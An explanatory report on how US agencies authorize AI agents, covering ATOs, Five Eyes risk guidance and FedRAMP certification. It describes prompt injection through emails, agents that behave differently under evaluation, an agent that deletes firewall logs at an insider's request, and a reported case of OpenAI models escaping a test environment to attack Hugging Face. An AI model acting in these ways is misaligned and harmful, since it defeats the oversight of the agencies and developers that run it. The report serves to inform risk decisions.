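# Authorizing AI agents for use in government systems: bans, certification and tiered approval

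## AI agents and the decision to let them into a government system

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, without a person directing each step. A government that wants to use one has to decide which records it can read, which it can change, and whether it can spend money or send messages in the government's name. In US federal agencies, a senior official studies the evidence about a system and signs an authorization to operate (ATO), a document in which the official accepts the risk of running it. This procedure is older than today's agents and does not fit them well in several respects. Governments can respond by banning agents, by certifying them once before use, or by granting access in tiers, with more access allowed as the risk proves manageable.

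### What an agent consists of

The US government's working definition of an AI agent system comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal computer systems. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the code that gives the model tools and lets it take "a range of discretionary actions". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists the parts more fully. It is joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the guidance on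 1 May 2026.

In an agent that handles a department's purchasing, the model, usually a large language model, reads a request and determines the next step. Tools are the interfaces through which the agent acts, here the email and payment systems. Data sources provide information, such as the contracts on file or a supplier's website, and memory carries information from one step or job to the next. Permissions determine which of these the agent can reach and what it can change there. Two agents with the same model can therefore pose very different risks if one can only look up contracts and the other can approve payments.

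*AI Agents* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a customer-service example to distinguish agents from chatbots. A generative AI system can answer a question about the status of an order, while an agent could work with other software to process the return. NIST makes a similar distinction. Its request covers systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. A person has a chance to catch a chatbot's mistake before anything happens, but a purchasing agent may already have spent the money by the time anyone notices an error.

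Ordinary software also makes payments and changes records, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote. An agent receives a goal, often loosely worded, and chooses the steps. Some agents also create sub-agents and assign them parts of the job. GAO found no universally agreed definition of an agent and lists properties that make a system more or less "agentic", so whether a product counts as an agent can be a matter of degree.

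### Who decides in a US agency, and how

The decision belongs to the authorizing official, a senior official who answers for the risk of running a system. Tenable's *Security Authorization*, a security company's copy of an older NIST text, adds that these officials oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. It calls authorization "an inherently federal responsibility". A vendor or contractor can prepare the evidence but cannot sign the authorization.

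The official works within the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that the White House budget office requires agencies to use. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the steps. They apply to "any type of system or technology", in the words of a short guide from NIST (2024), so an agency that installs an agent already falls under them. (National security systems have their own rules.)

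In the first step, Prepare, the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and draws the authorization boundary, which defines what the approval will cover. In the second step, Categorize, it grades the harm that a failure could do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) has agencies separately grade the loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they should not), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (people cannot get it when they need it). The potential impact of each loss is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The worst of the three grades sets the level for the whole system. For example, a purchasing system is moderate if a false payment order would do serious harm, even if its contracts are barely sensitive.

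These levels measure how bad a loss would be, not how likely it is. NIST treats likelihood as a separate factor in risk, along with threats and vulnerabilities. A moderate system can therefore stay moderate after an agent is added, even if the agent makes a false payment much more likely. The level would rise only if the agent made worse harm possible, for instance by connecting the purchasing system to a more sensitive one.

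Staff use the impact level to select a starting set of controls (safeguards such as access rules and logging), which they adjust to the system and put in place. An assessor then checks whether the controls are present, work as intended and have the desired effect. The system's owner fixes some of the faults the assessor finds and enters others in a plan of action with repair dates.

The authorizing official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, the plan of action and a summary. After consulting the agency's senior risk officer, the official can sign, refuse, or require fixes first. The official must authorize the system "before commencing operations", according to the NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*. A signed ATO includes terms and conditions, which can restrict how the system operates, and either an expiry date or a schedule for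 reviewing the decision. It can also name events that would trigger an earlier review.

The official accepts the risk that remains after all the controls are in place, and NIST assumes there is always some. This risk may harm the agency's work, reputation and property, as well as individuals, other organizations or the nation. The official therefore accepts risk on behalf of people who have no say, such as a supplier whose payment goes to a thief. Staff can analyze the risk, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept it. An ATO is a named person's decision that a known remaining risk is worth bearing, and it does not guarantee that the system is safe.

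The last step, Monitor, lasts as long as the system runs. Staff track the controls and any changes to the system, and the official can withdraw approval if the risk grows too large.

### What an agent changes in that decision

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to NIST's request broadly agreed that agents bring new security threats, and that established cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting. The respondents chose to write in, so their views may not represent the field, but the Five Eyes agencies also advise organizations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. The difficulty is that the authorizing official has limited knowledge when signing.

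An assessor's tests support a decision to authorize a system because a control that worked on the day of the test should work the same way afterwards. But an agent's behaviour varies with its input, and even identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the agent's surroundings change. A test therefore covers only a sample of what the agent might do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that some agents may behave differently when they are under evaluation, which would bias the sample in the agent's favour. GAO also says that many existing test methods do not suit agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with the other systems around it.

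The model can also change after an official authorizes the system. NIST tells agencies to watch for any "significant change", meaning one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new or upgraded application or operating system, but the 2018 text does not mention AI models. Replacing the model while keeping the same tools would seem to qualify, since the model chooses the agent's actions, but each agency sets its own criteria. NIST also tells agencies to recheck only the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results for the rest. This works well for a new cryptographic module, but it is much harder to tell which earlier results still hold after a change of model.

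An AI agent's authority in other systems comes from the keys or tokens it uses to access them. Those systems respond to the credential regardless of what prompted the request. Anyone who steals the credential, or manipulates the agent into using it for them, gets all the access it grants.

Finally, text that an agent reads can redirect it. A language model takes in its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and may follow a command that an attacker has planted in the material. Security specialists call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the command arrives through a web page, document or message that the agent consults. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. For the authorizing official, this blurs the authorization boundary, because an email from outside the boundary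 can affect what happens inside it.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. NIST's list of new risks includes a model that pursues its goal in a way its designers did not want, even though nobody has tampered with it.

### The five kinds of risk in the Five Eyes guidance

The May 2026 guidance sorts these dangers into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It illustrates each group with an invented scenario of how a failure could unfold. The scenarios are not evidence of how often such failures happen.

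In the scenario for privilege risks, an organization lets an agent manage purchasing approvals and correspondence with vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organization had rated low-risk, and gains all the agent's access. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments. The activity raises no alerts, because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent and the audit logs look legitimate. Security engineers call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

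The one-time permission review in that story is also a design and configuration risk. In the guidance's scenario for this group of risks, a customer-support agent keeps using access decisions made at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component from an outside supplier, the agent still relies on those decisions for requests it should check individually, and weak separation between systems lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

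Behaviour risks arise from what the agent chooses to do. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running might turn off security updates because they require restarts. A malicious insider might ask a patching agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. Excess access and misplaced trust can make the purchasing scenario end badly even if the procurement agent doesn't go wrong in this way.

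Other agents' trust in the procurement agent belongs to the structural group, which covers failures that spread through connections. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe planning, retrieval and execution agents that keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output that others accept as true, and one starts using a malicious tool that spreads the damage. An assessor who examined each agent separately could miss these failures.

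Accountability is at risk when people can't reconstruct what AI agents did. If several agents each handle a small part of approving a wrong payment, the logs may not show which one erred or which design choice was at fault. The authorizing official is still accountable for the outcome, even if no one can explain it. Agents can also work faster than people can follow. Keeping a person in the process is a common answer, but it takes staff, and an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has called it untenable because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

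### Bans, certification and tiers

A blanket ban excludes a product, a vendor or a whole kind of software, whatever the task. The government can impose one without knowing much about how any particular agent behaves, but it must be able to say what the ban covers. That is easy for a named vendor and harder for "AI agents", a term with no agreed definition. The government must also be able to find the software on its own networks, including inside products it bought for other purposes, and it must judge in advance that no use it gives up would have been worth the risk.

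Certification is a finding, made before use, that a product meets a fixed set of requirements. It differs from an ATO, in which an official accepts the risk of running a system in a particular setting. Older federal usage called that acceptance "accreditation", a term NIST still keeps in its glossary. The closest large-scale precedent for certifying agents is FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Certification requires the government to know which requirements will predict safe behaviour in offices the assessor never saw, and whether the product in use is still the one that passed. NIST already allows a single "type authorization" for a system that an organization installs in many places, but the copies must match in features such as software, configuration and the kinds of information they handle, and a local official still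 has to accept the risk at each site. Two copies of an agent with different tools would be hard to fit under that rule.

Tiered authorization sets stricter conditions for agents that could do more harm, given their task, access and autonomy. The Five Eyes agencies favour a version that begins with low-risk tasks. The government can start without knowing how an agent will perform in every job, but it needs to rank the jobs by the harm they could cause, be sure that the limits on each tier hold in practice, and decide what record of good performance would justify moving an agent up. The official can write such limits into an ATO's terms and conditions. The federal impact levels supply only part of the ranking because they grade whole systems, and the same moderate-impact system can be used both to look up a supplier's address and to approve a payment to that supplier.

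## How a cloud service is approved for US government use

An agency that buys an AI agent as a cloud service normally needs two approvals. FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, assesses and certifies the service. An authorizing official at the agency then decides whether to accept the risk of using it. Law and White House policy require agencies to follow the programme's rules when their systems use cloud services, according to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*.

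Whether FedRAMP applies depends on how the agency uses a product. Under FedRAMP's guidance on scope, a coding assistant such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot is in scope when it works on private code, but not when all the code is public. Software that an agency installs in its own cloud account is also out of scope, though the cloud platform it runs on is covered. An agency could therefore build an agent that never goes through FedRAMP, even if the commercial model it uses has to.

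### The traditional route

In 2025, a company that wanted to sell agencies a cloud service for handling purchases could seek approval through FedRAMP's established route, called Rev5. The name refers to the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls.

The company first had to find a sponsor, an agency willing to authorize the service before any other did. It could strengthen its case by hiring a third-party assessor to write a readiness report, which put the service on FedRAMP's public Marketplace as "FedRAMP Ready". The sponsor did not accept risk for other agencies or have to monitor the service for them. But FedRAMP warned that going first could mean extra work if the company's documents were unclear or inconsistent.

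The company then wrote a system security plan, which described the service, defined its boundary and explained how the service met each required control. FedRAMP told companies to assign at least a technical writer, a technical expert and a project manager to the job. It also recommended that the sponsor review each document before the company started the next, to avoid rework after testing.

The company then chose and paid a third-party assessor, which wrote a test plan, tested the service and reported the risks it found. The company had to stop changing the service during the tests, which is hard for an AI developer that releases new models every few months. The company responded to the findings with a plan of action, and it and the assessor presented their work to the sponsor, whose staff could ask for more tests. If the authorizing official accepted the remaining risk, they signed an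 ATO letter.

FedRAMP reviewed the package only after that, and describes its own review as "cursory". Reviewers checked that the documents were complete and all listed the same weaknesses. Once the company had dealt with their questions, FedRAMP marked the service as certified on the Marketplace. Most of the scrutiny thus came from an assessor the company was paying and an agency that already wanted the product.

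Other agencies could now ask for the package and reuse its evidence, though each still had to sign its own ATO. Every month the company gave its government customers vulnerability scans, an updated plan of action and any requests to make significant changes. An assessor tested the service again each year.

### What FedRAMP certifies and what the agency accepts

The new term for the result is "FedRAMP certification". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, it replaces "FedRAMP authorization" because the old term led many people inside and outside government to believe that the programme had accepted a service's risk for every agency, which it never did.

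The agency's official accepts the risk of one particular use, which FedRAMP says includes the information the service will process, the settings the agency chooses, the integrations it turns on and the controls its own staff operate. FedRAMP tells agencies never to write an ATO for a cloud service by itself. A department that bought the purchasing service would authorize its own purchasing system, with the cloud service as an outside component, and would document who can use the service and which databases it can reach. If the department is unsure, FedRAMP suggests a short pilot, which also needs authorization. The pilot would use public or otherwise negligible-impact information, and the department would settle the users, duration and exit criteria beforehand.

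Agencies have less freedom in what they ask of the vendor. FedRAMP (2026) forbids them to require security information beyond its own list unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies the programme. This spares vendors from answering a different questionnaire for every customer. But the list does not include evidence of how an AI agent behaves, so an official who wants to require that evidence from the vendor first needs approval from the agency's head or a delegate. The rule still allows the agency to ask general questions and run its own tests.

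### The same service under FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a faster route to approval, in March 2025. The programme first piloted it on services with low security needs. It received 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025 and finished reviewing 13 of them during the pilot, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A second pilot, at the moderate level, drew 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP granted the first approvals from it on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). The programme opened 20x generally in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

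The opening came with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook for both routes that took effect on 4 July 2026. FedRAMP will begin enforcing the rules in January 2027. It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027 and will keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028. The official text is a set of machine-readable files, and the human-readable version is only for reference, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

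Under 20x, the company offering the service does not need a sponsor. It lists the service on the Marketplace, chooses the class of certification it wants and gathers its evidence. An independent assessor still has to examine the service for every class except the lowest. FedRAMP (2026) requires the company to have checked its package within the previous seven days and the assessor to have finished within the previous three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor only needs to review what has changed since. The company has to apply in its own name, because applications from assessors had left it unclear who was responsible for the contents. FedRAMP then decides on the certification without waiting for an agency to issue an ATO.

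The evidence a company must provide has also changed. Under Rev5 it described its controls in prose, whereas under 20x it has to show that it achieves a list of outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. One of them, on least privilege, requires measures to ensure that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links that sentence to about 50 entries in NIST's catalogue. Another indicator reads, in full, "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored."

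The higher classes require the company to keep verifying each indicator automatically. For least privilege, it might run a daily script that compares every account's permissions with the holder's job, and another that tries to open restricted records from an ordinary account. The company supplies much of its package in JSON, a structured text format, so an agency can load it directly into its risk-management software. Repeated checks keep the evidence more current than a written document would, but they detect only the failures they were designed to find.

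FedRAMP also replaced its low, moderate and high impact levels with four certification classes. The table gives the 20x requirements and the status on 3 November 2026, as reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Nearest older label | Automated checks per indicator | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Optional | Seven |
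| B | Low | At least one, recommended | 12 from the pilots, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | At least two, required | Perplexity under the full rules; OpenAI, Filevine and a dozen others from the pilots |
| D | High | At least four, required | None |

A company can enter Class A using an assessment it already has, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of security controls. Class A is meant to be temporary, so once a service has a federal customer, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026). The programme planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027.

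The classes indicate how much evidence exists about a service and how rigorous that evidence is. They are not a form of tiered authorization, and FedRAMP says that they do not replace an agency's own grading of its system. Like the impact levels, they do not separate an AI agent's harmless tasks from its dangerous ones.

### Priority for AI services

On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, asked FedRAMP to put AI services at the front of the queue. The programme agreed within a week. The priority covers conversational AI for routine and repeated use by federal workers, and FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for it:

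- The service has to offer the account controls that large organizations expect, including single sign-on and access by role.
- The provider has to keep each customer's data separate, and whatever a model learns from that data cannot leave the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act have to want the service, or the Council has to recommend it.
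- Agencies have to be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing government-wide contract.
- The provider has to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

These criteria favor services that are in demand and vendors that are ready to sell to government. None of them covers what the AI does once it is connected to other systems, which is understandable for a policy written with chatbots in mind. The priority given to AI also had a downside for other vendors, as GSA acknowledged in its announcement that it would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

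OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to qualify. Priority effectively meant that OpenAI didn't have to find a sponsor, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. OpenAI had earlier approached USAID, the foreign aid agency, about sponsoring it. The company planned to finish at the low level by early November 2025, but a government shutdown kept FedRAMP from meeting providers between 1 October and 13 November. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists 9 January 2026 as the certification date. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached the moderate level.

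By November 2025, Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was one of two services with priority. GSA (2025) noted this when it signed a purchasing agreement with the company. Perplexity obtained a low-level certification in February 2026, and around the start of November it became the first company to earn Class C under the full 2026 rules. OpenAI's Class C certificate and Google's Class B certificate for Gemini for Government date from the pilots. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had entered the process.

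It is hard to tell how widely agencies use these services. FedRAMP said publicly in November that products from the pilots were already widely used but that it lacked the data to show this on the Marketplace. OpenAI's Marketplace entry that month listed one agency authorization.

### What the certificate of an AI service covers

FedRAMP wrote its indicators for cloud services in general, and AI companies have to meet them too. They cover how the provider controls access to its systems, manages encryption keys, restricts network traffic, tracks vulnerabilities in its suppliers' software and recovers from failures. An agency about to send internal documents to an outside company has good reason to want all this checked, because someone who breaks into the provider's systems could read those documents even if the model behaves well.

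None of the indicators on access, logging, change management or suppliers tests what a model does with a request. A service could pass every automated check and still follow a command that an attacker had hidden in an email. A few indicators help contain the damage. One requires the provider to limit the privileges of "non-user accounts" (those used by software) and to grant access only when needed. That applies only inside the provider's service, so if an agency gives an agent a key to the agency's own payment system, the agency has to set the limits on that key.

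A certificate also covers only part of a product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the limits of the government version. As of October 2026, that version offered only ChatGPT's Chat mode, with a separate Work mode "coming soon". Web search used stored copies of pages instead of the live web. Agencies could use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only through its command-line program, in one specific version, with a configuration file they were not allowed to edit.

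Some of these limits would matter to an official worried about prompt injection, because an agent that reads the live web takes in text that anyone can change. But the official can't tell from the class whether a service has these limits. Perplexity also holds a Class C certificate, and its certified service does search the live web. To find out, the official has to read the package and the provider's own list of features.

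Connected tools are mostly the agency's concern. FedRAMP expects agencies to consider the outside services that a provider relies on, and it leaves the authorizing official responsible for integrations that the agency itself enables. In the purchasing example, the certificate would cover the company's servers and staff accounts, but not the agency's decision to let the agent send email and approve payments. Most of the dangers in the Five Eyes guidance arise from that decision.

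### When the provider changes the model

A certificate describes a service at one moment, but cloud providers change their services constantly. Under the traditional process, providers needed agency approval for significant changes. FedRAMP has been moving them to a system of notices, partly so that the government gets new capabilities "without undue delay" (FedRAMP, *Delivering Significant Change*, 2026).

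The provider decides for itself how to classify each change, and it has to keep records of its reasoning that FedRAMP can ask to see. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the options:

- A *routine recurring* change, such as an ordinary security patch, needs no notice.
- An *adaptive* change modifies the service without introducing significant new security risks. The provider has to notify its customers within 10 business days after finishing.
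- A *transformative* change alters the service's risk profile or gives customers significantly different duties. The provider has to send its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It sends further notices after it finishes and after it verifies the result.
- A move to a different certification class requires a new assessment.

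Of these changes, only a move to another class normally needs the government's permission. FedRAMP can require a delay or advance approval for the others only as part of a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider.

Unlike NIST's general guidance, FedRAMP's rules mention AI models. Adding models to an already approved AI service is an adaptive change, as long as no new service gains access to the government's data. Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way is a transformative change, for instance if it brings in another company's service or trains on the data. In these examples, the category depends on where the data goes. A new model that runs on the same servers under the same privacy terms counts as a modest, adaptive change, even if it would act very differently when given the same tools.

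OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, then its newest, to the public on 9 July 2026. Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise could use them one day later under the existing certificate, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. An unnamed source told the outlet that several of the models became available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services in late July. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced, which OpenAI intended for work such as coding, biology and cybersecurity.

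How much notice OpenAI owed agencies depends on whether the models were an adaptive or a transformative change. If they were an adaptive change that OpenAI finished on 10 July, a notice on 24 July would have been on time, two weeks after staff could start using them. If they were a transformative change with the same launch date, the first notice would have been due in late May, a month before OpenAI showed the models to its first outside partners. OpenAI held a pilot certificate and did not have to adopt the 2026 rules until January 2027, so it may have been following the pilot's version. That version also let providers make most significant changes without approval. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, authorizing officials were expected to account for the risk of such changes when they first authorized the service.

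FedRAMP's example clearly supports classifying the change as "adaptive", which seems reasonable for a chatbot because a person reads each answer, the data stays where it was, and a newer model may well be better at refusing malicious instructions. The case for "transformative" rests on the other half of the rule, which concerns whether a change alters the service's risk profile. A model with stronger hacking skills plausibly alters that profile once it has tools to act with.

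That month, a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of a testing environment and carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of any company that approached security in such a way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". He was criticizing how developers protect their tests, and the attack did not come from the government version of ChatGPT. Still, the attack was evidence about how one of the new models could behave, and the procedure for adding a model to a certified service did not require anyone to consider it.

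The same procedure could bring in more capable agents. OpenAI has said that it will use change notifications to add features to the government version, and it lists Work mode and wider access to Codex among its plans. An official who wants to retest an agent before its model changes has to make that a condition of the agency's own ATO. OpenAI offers government developers fixed snapshots of its models, which would let an agency keep an agent's model unchanged during the tests. But it does not offer them its legacy models, so the agency can delay the change only as long as OpenAI keeps the old snapshot available.

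## What cloud accreditation achieved and where it failed

FedRAMP began in 2011, and GSA describes its approach as "do once, use many times". Agencies increasingly reused its approvals. But until 2025 it approved few services and took a long time to approve each one, and many agencies used cloud services that it had never approved.

### How much agencies reused approvals

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) counted 390 authorizations through FedRAMP at 24 major agencies in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. By April 2023 the same agencies had 1,478, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). These figures count each agency's use of a service separately, so ten agencies using the same email product add ten to the total. FedRAMP had approved 300 services by April 2023, an average of about five authorizations per service, including the sponsoring agency's own.

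If every agency had assessed every service for itself, the government would have needed up to 1,478 full assessments instead of about 300. The real saving was smaller because agencies would probably have bought fewer services or informally borrowed each other's paperwork, and because under FedRAMP each one still had to read the package and sign its own ATO. Reuse was also uneven, with six of the 24 agencies holding at least 100 authorizations each and 13 holding fewer than 50.

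Almost half of the agencies told GAO in 2019 that, in their opinion, the programme had improved the security of their data.

Agencies signed another 350 reuse ATOs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). The trend since then is harder to follow because FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its public Marketplace in July 2026.

Agencies still had few cloud services to choose from. FedRAMP approved just over 350 in its first 13 years. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) puts approved services at less than 1 percent of those sold commercially, although NASA officials told GAO that the FedRAMP Marketplace includes many of the major ones.

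### What an approval cost

For its 2024 audit, GAO sent a questionnaire to six agencies that had sponsored services and to 13 providers. It picked eight of the providers through a random sample of services approved between 2020 and 2022, and the other five because agencies used their products most.

Five of the agencies gave cost estimates for 59 sponsorships. Nearly all fell between $69,000 and $400,000, with a few as low as $12,000 and one at $706,000. Eight providers reported costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million, totaling about $12.4 million.

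Much of this spread comes from what providers and agencies chose to count. One provider's figure of $367,000 covered only its third-party assessor, while a small company's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. The Treasury, which gave the highest agency figure, included the cost of authorizing its own systems that used the service. The Department of Labor had not tracked its costs.

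GAO concluded that the White House budget office could not tell from such data whether it was meeting its goal of making approvals cheaper. In July 2024, the budget office told agencies to start reporting what they spend. Central approval plausibly saves money, since agencies often reuse it, but after more than a decade the government did not have the figures to show it.

### Faster reviews with fewer staff

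FedRAMP now says that in late 2024 it was "a program operating in crisis". Its final review, which came after the assessor's tests and the sponsor's decision, was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A company new to the process could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor at all. Nearly 90 services were in the queue, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024.

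The government had made the problem worse by closing one of its two routes to approval. Until May 2024, a company could apply to the Joint Authorization Board instead of finding a sponsor. The board was made up of the chief information officers of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. FedRAMP ended that route before it had a replacement. In a letter to GSA, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this left companies already partway through the process with indefinite uncertainty and continuing costs.

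FedRAMP's numbers changed quickly in 2025. The table uses FedRAMP's own account of the year, a 2024 total that a GSA spokesperson gave FedScoop, and staff counts from FedRAMP's published roadmap.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Services approved in the fiscal year | 49 (2024) | 144 (2025), including 13 in the first 20x pilot |
| FedRAMP's final review | More than a year | Under 30 days |
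| Services in the backlog | Nearly 90 | None |
| Staff | 80 (January 2025) | 28 (end of September 2025) |

Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports a similar estimate from GSA, about five weeks compared with more than a year. The 30-day figure covers only the last step, not the months a company spends preparing its documents and its assessor spends on tests. Demand was also rising. By the end of July, FedRAMP had received 69 packages through the traditional route, already more than the 67 in all of 2023, the previous record year (FedRAMP, 2025).

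FedRAMP managed this with a shrinking staff partly by moving nearly everyone onto the backlog and dropping most other work. It also sped up by asking less of each review. Its governing board agreed that reviewers should check whether agencies had the information they needed to judge a service's risk, and should stop trying to eliminate all risk themselves. The totals don't measure how much useful scrutiny was lost as a result.

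The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, targeted FedRAMP early, according to the news organization ProPublica. The cuts were not part of a plan to make reviews more efficient. The program's budget for fiscal year 2026 was about $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP hoped to grow to 43 people that year but began with nearly ten federal posts unfilled and a hiring freeze in force.

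The new route also took longer to arrive than one might expect from the pilots. Will reports that the first full certification came more than 17 months after the announcement of 20x, and that it was in Class A, the entry level.

### Agencies that went around the programme

The White House budget office has required agencies to use FedRAMP since 2011, but for years it did little to check that they complied. For the 2019 audit, GAO surveyed 24 agencies and 47 cloud providers. Fifteen agencies said they did not always use the programme. One of them was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP approval, and the other 14 were using 157 in total. Thirty-one of the 47 providers also said that agencies had used their unapproved services in fiscal year 2017.

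GAO also examined authorization files at four agencies, including GSA itself, and found gaps in all of them. Some security plans did not fully describe the controls in place, and some assessment reports did not summarize test results. Officials partly blamed unclear guidance from FedRAMP. The gaps matter for reuse because a second agency that relies on an incomplete file also inherits whatever the first one missed.

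The 2024 audit listed nine agencies as using unapproved services, down from 15. One of the nine was again GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 15 came from GAO's own survey, while the nine came from agencies' reports to the budget office, which had not made sure that the reports were complete. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Treasury told GAO that they had used unapproved services, yet neither is among the nine. Their officials said that some of these services met a particular need and others were older than FedRAMP. GAO found that by fiscal year 2025 the budget office had a working process for checking compliance.

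GAO's 2026 report on cloud purchasing helps explain why agencies went around the rules. Its auditors interviewed senior officials at 24 agencies, and 15 of the agencies had trouble finding approved vendors. At 11 of those, officials had given up on a purchase or delayed it significantly because the vendor could not or would not go through FedRAMP. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to restart a purchase with another company after its approved vendor left the programme because staying in cost too much. Two vendors that the Department of Transportation was sponsoring withdrew midway.

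Some agencies responded by sponsoring vendors themselves or looking for partners to share the work. Others accepted the risk of using an unapproved provider. These interviews mostly describe the traditional process, since GAO's information reflects conditions as of March 2025, the month GSA announced 20x. Agencies have also found ways to ease the requirement. In July 2026, the VA told vendors that they could win cloud contracts without already holding a certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

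While approval is slow, a rule that allows only approved products in effect bans all others. Under FedRAMP, that ban covered almost the whole commercial market, and agencies' answers to GAO show that many did not fully comply with it.

### The case of Microsoft's GCC High

The best-documented failure of a FedRAMP review concerns Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government work that includes email and Teams. ProPublica reconstructed the case in 2026 from internal memos, emails, minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several spoke anonymously, and Microsoft disputes parts of the account.

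The Justice Department sponsored GCC High and authorized it in early 2020, after a third-party assessor and then the department's own staff had evaluated it. The department soon deployed it widely. The FedRAMP Marketplace listed the product as "in process", which other buyers could take as an encouraging sign. FedRAMP received the package for final review that April.

The reviewers asked for diagrams of how data moves between servers and where Microsoft encrypts it. A general assurance that a service uses encryption is not enough, because an intruder needs only one unencrypted link. Microsoft replied that drawing the diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not identify where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template,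 but Microsoft's diagrams were never detailed enough for the reviewers, who said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this material.

Microsoft's explanation is that FedRAMP never defined what it required. "There was always something missing because there was no standard," said John Bergin, the company's liaison with the programme. Two people who had helped build Microsoft's government services said another reason was that the company's own engineers had struggled to map products built on decades-old code.

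In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director told Microsoft that the review of GCC High was over and that it would have to start again if it still wanted approval. By then the Justice Department was committed to the product. At a meeting that December, the official who had authorized it there sided with Microsoft and criticized FedRAMP's work. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says this had no connection with her decisions on GCC High.) Other agencies had also adopted the product, as had defence contractors, whose cloud services had to meet FedRAMP's standards.

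A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team reviewed only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but also noted that refusing approval "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP approved the product on 26 December 2024, on condition of continued oversight, and attached a report that listed the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks.

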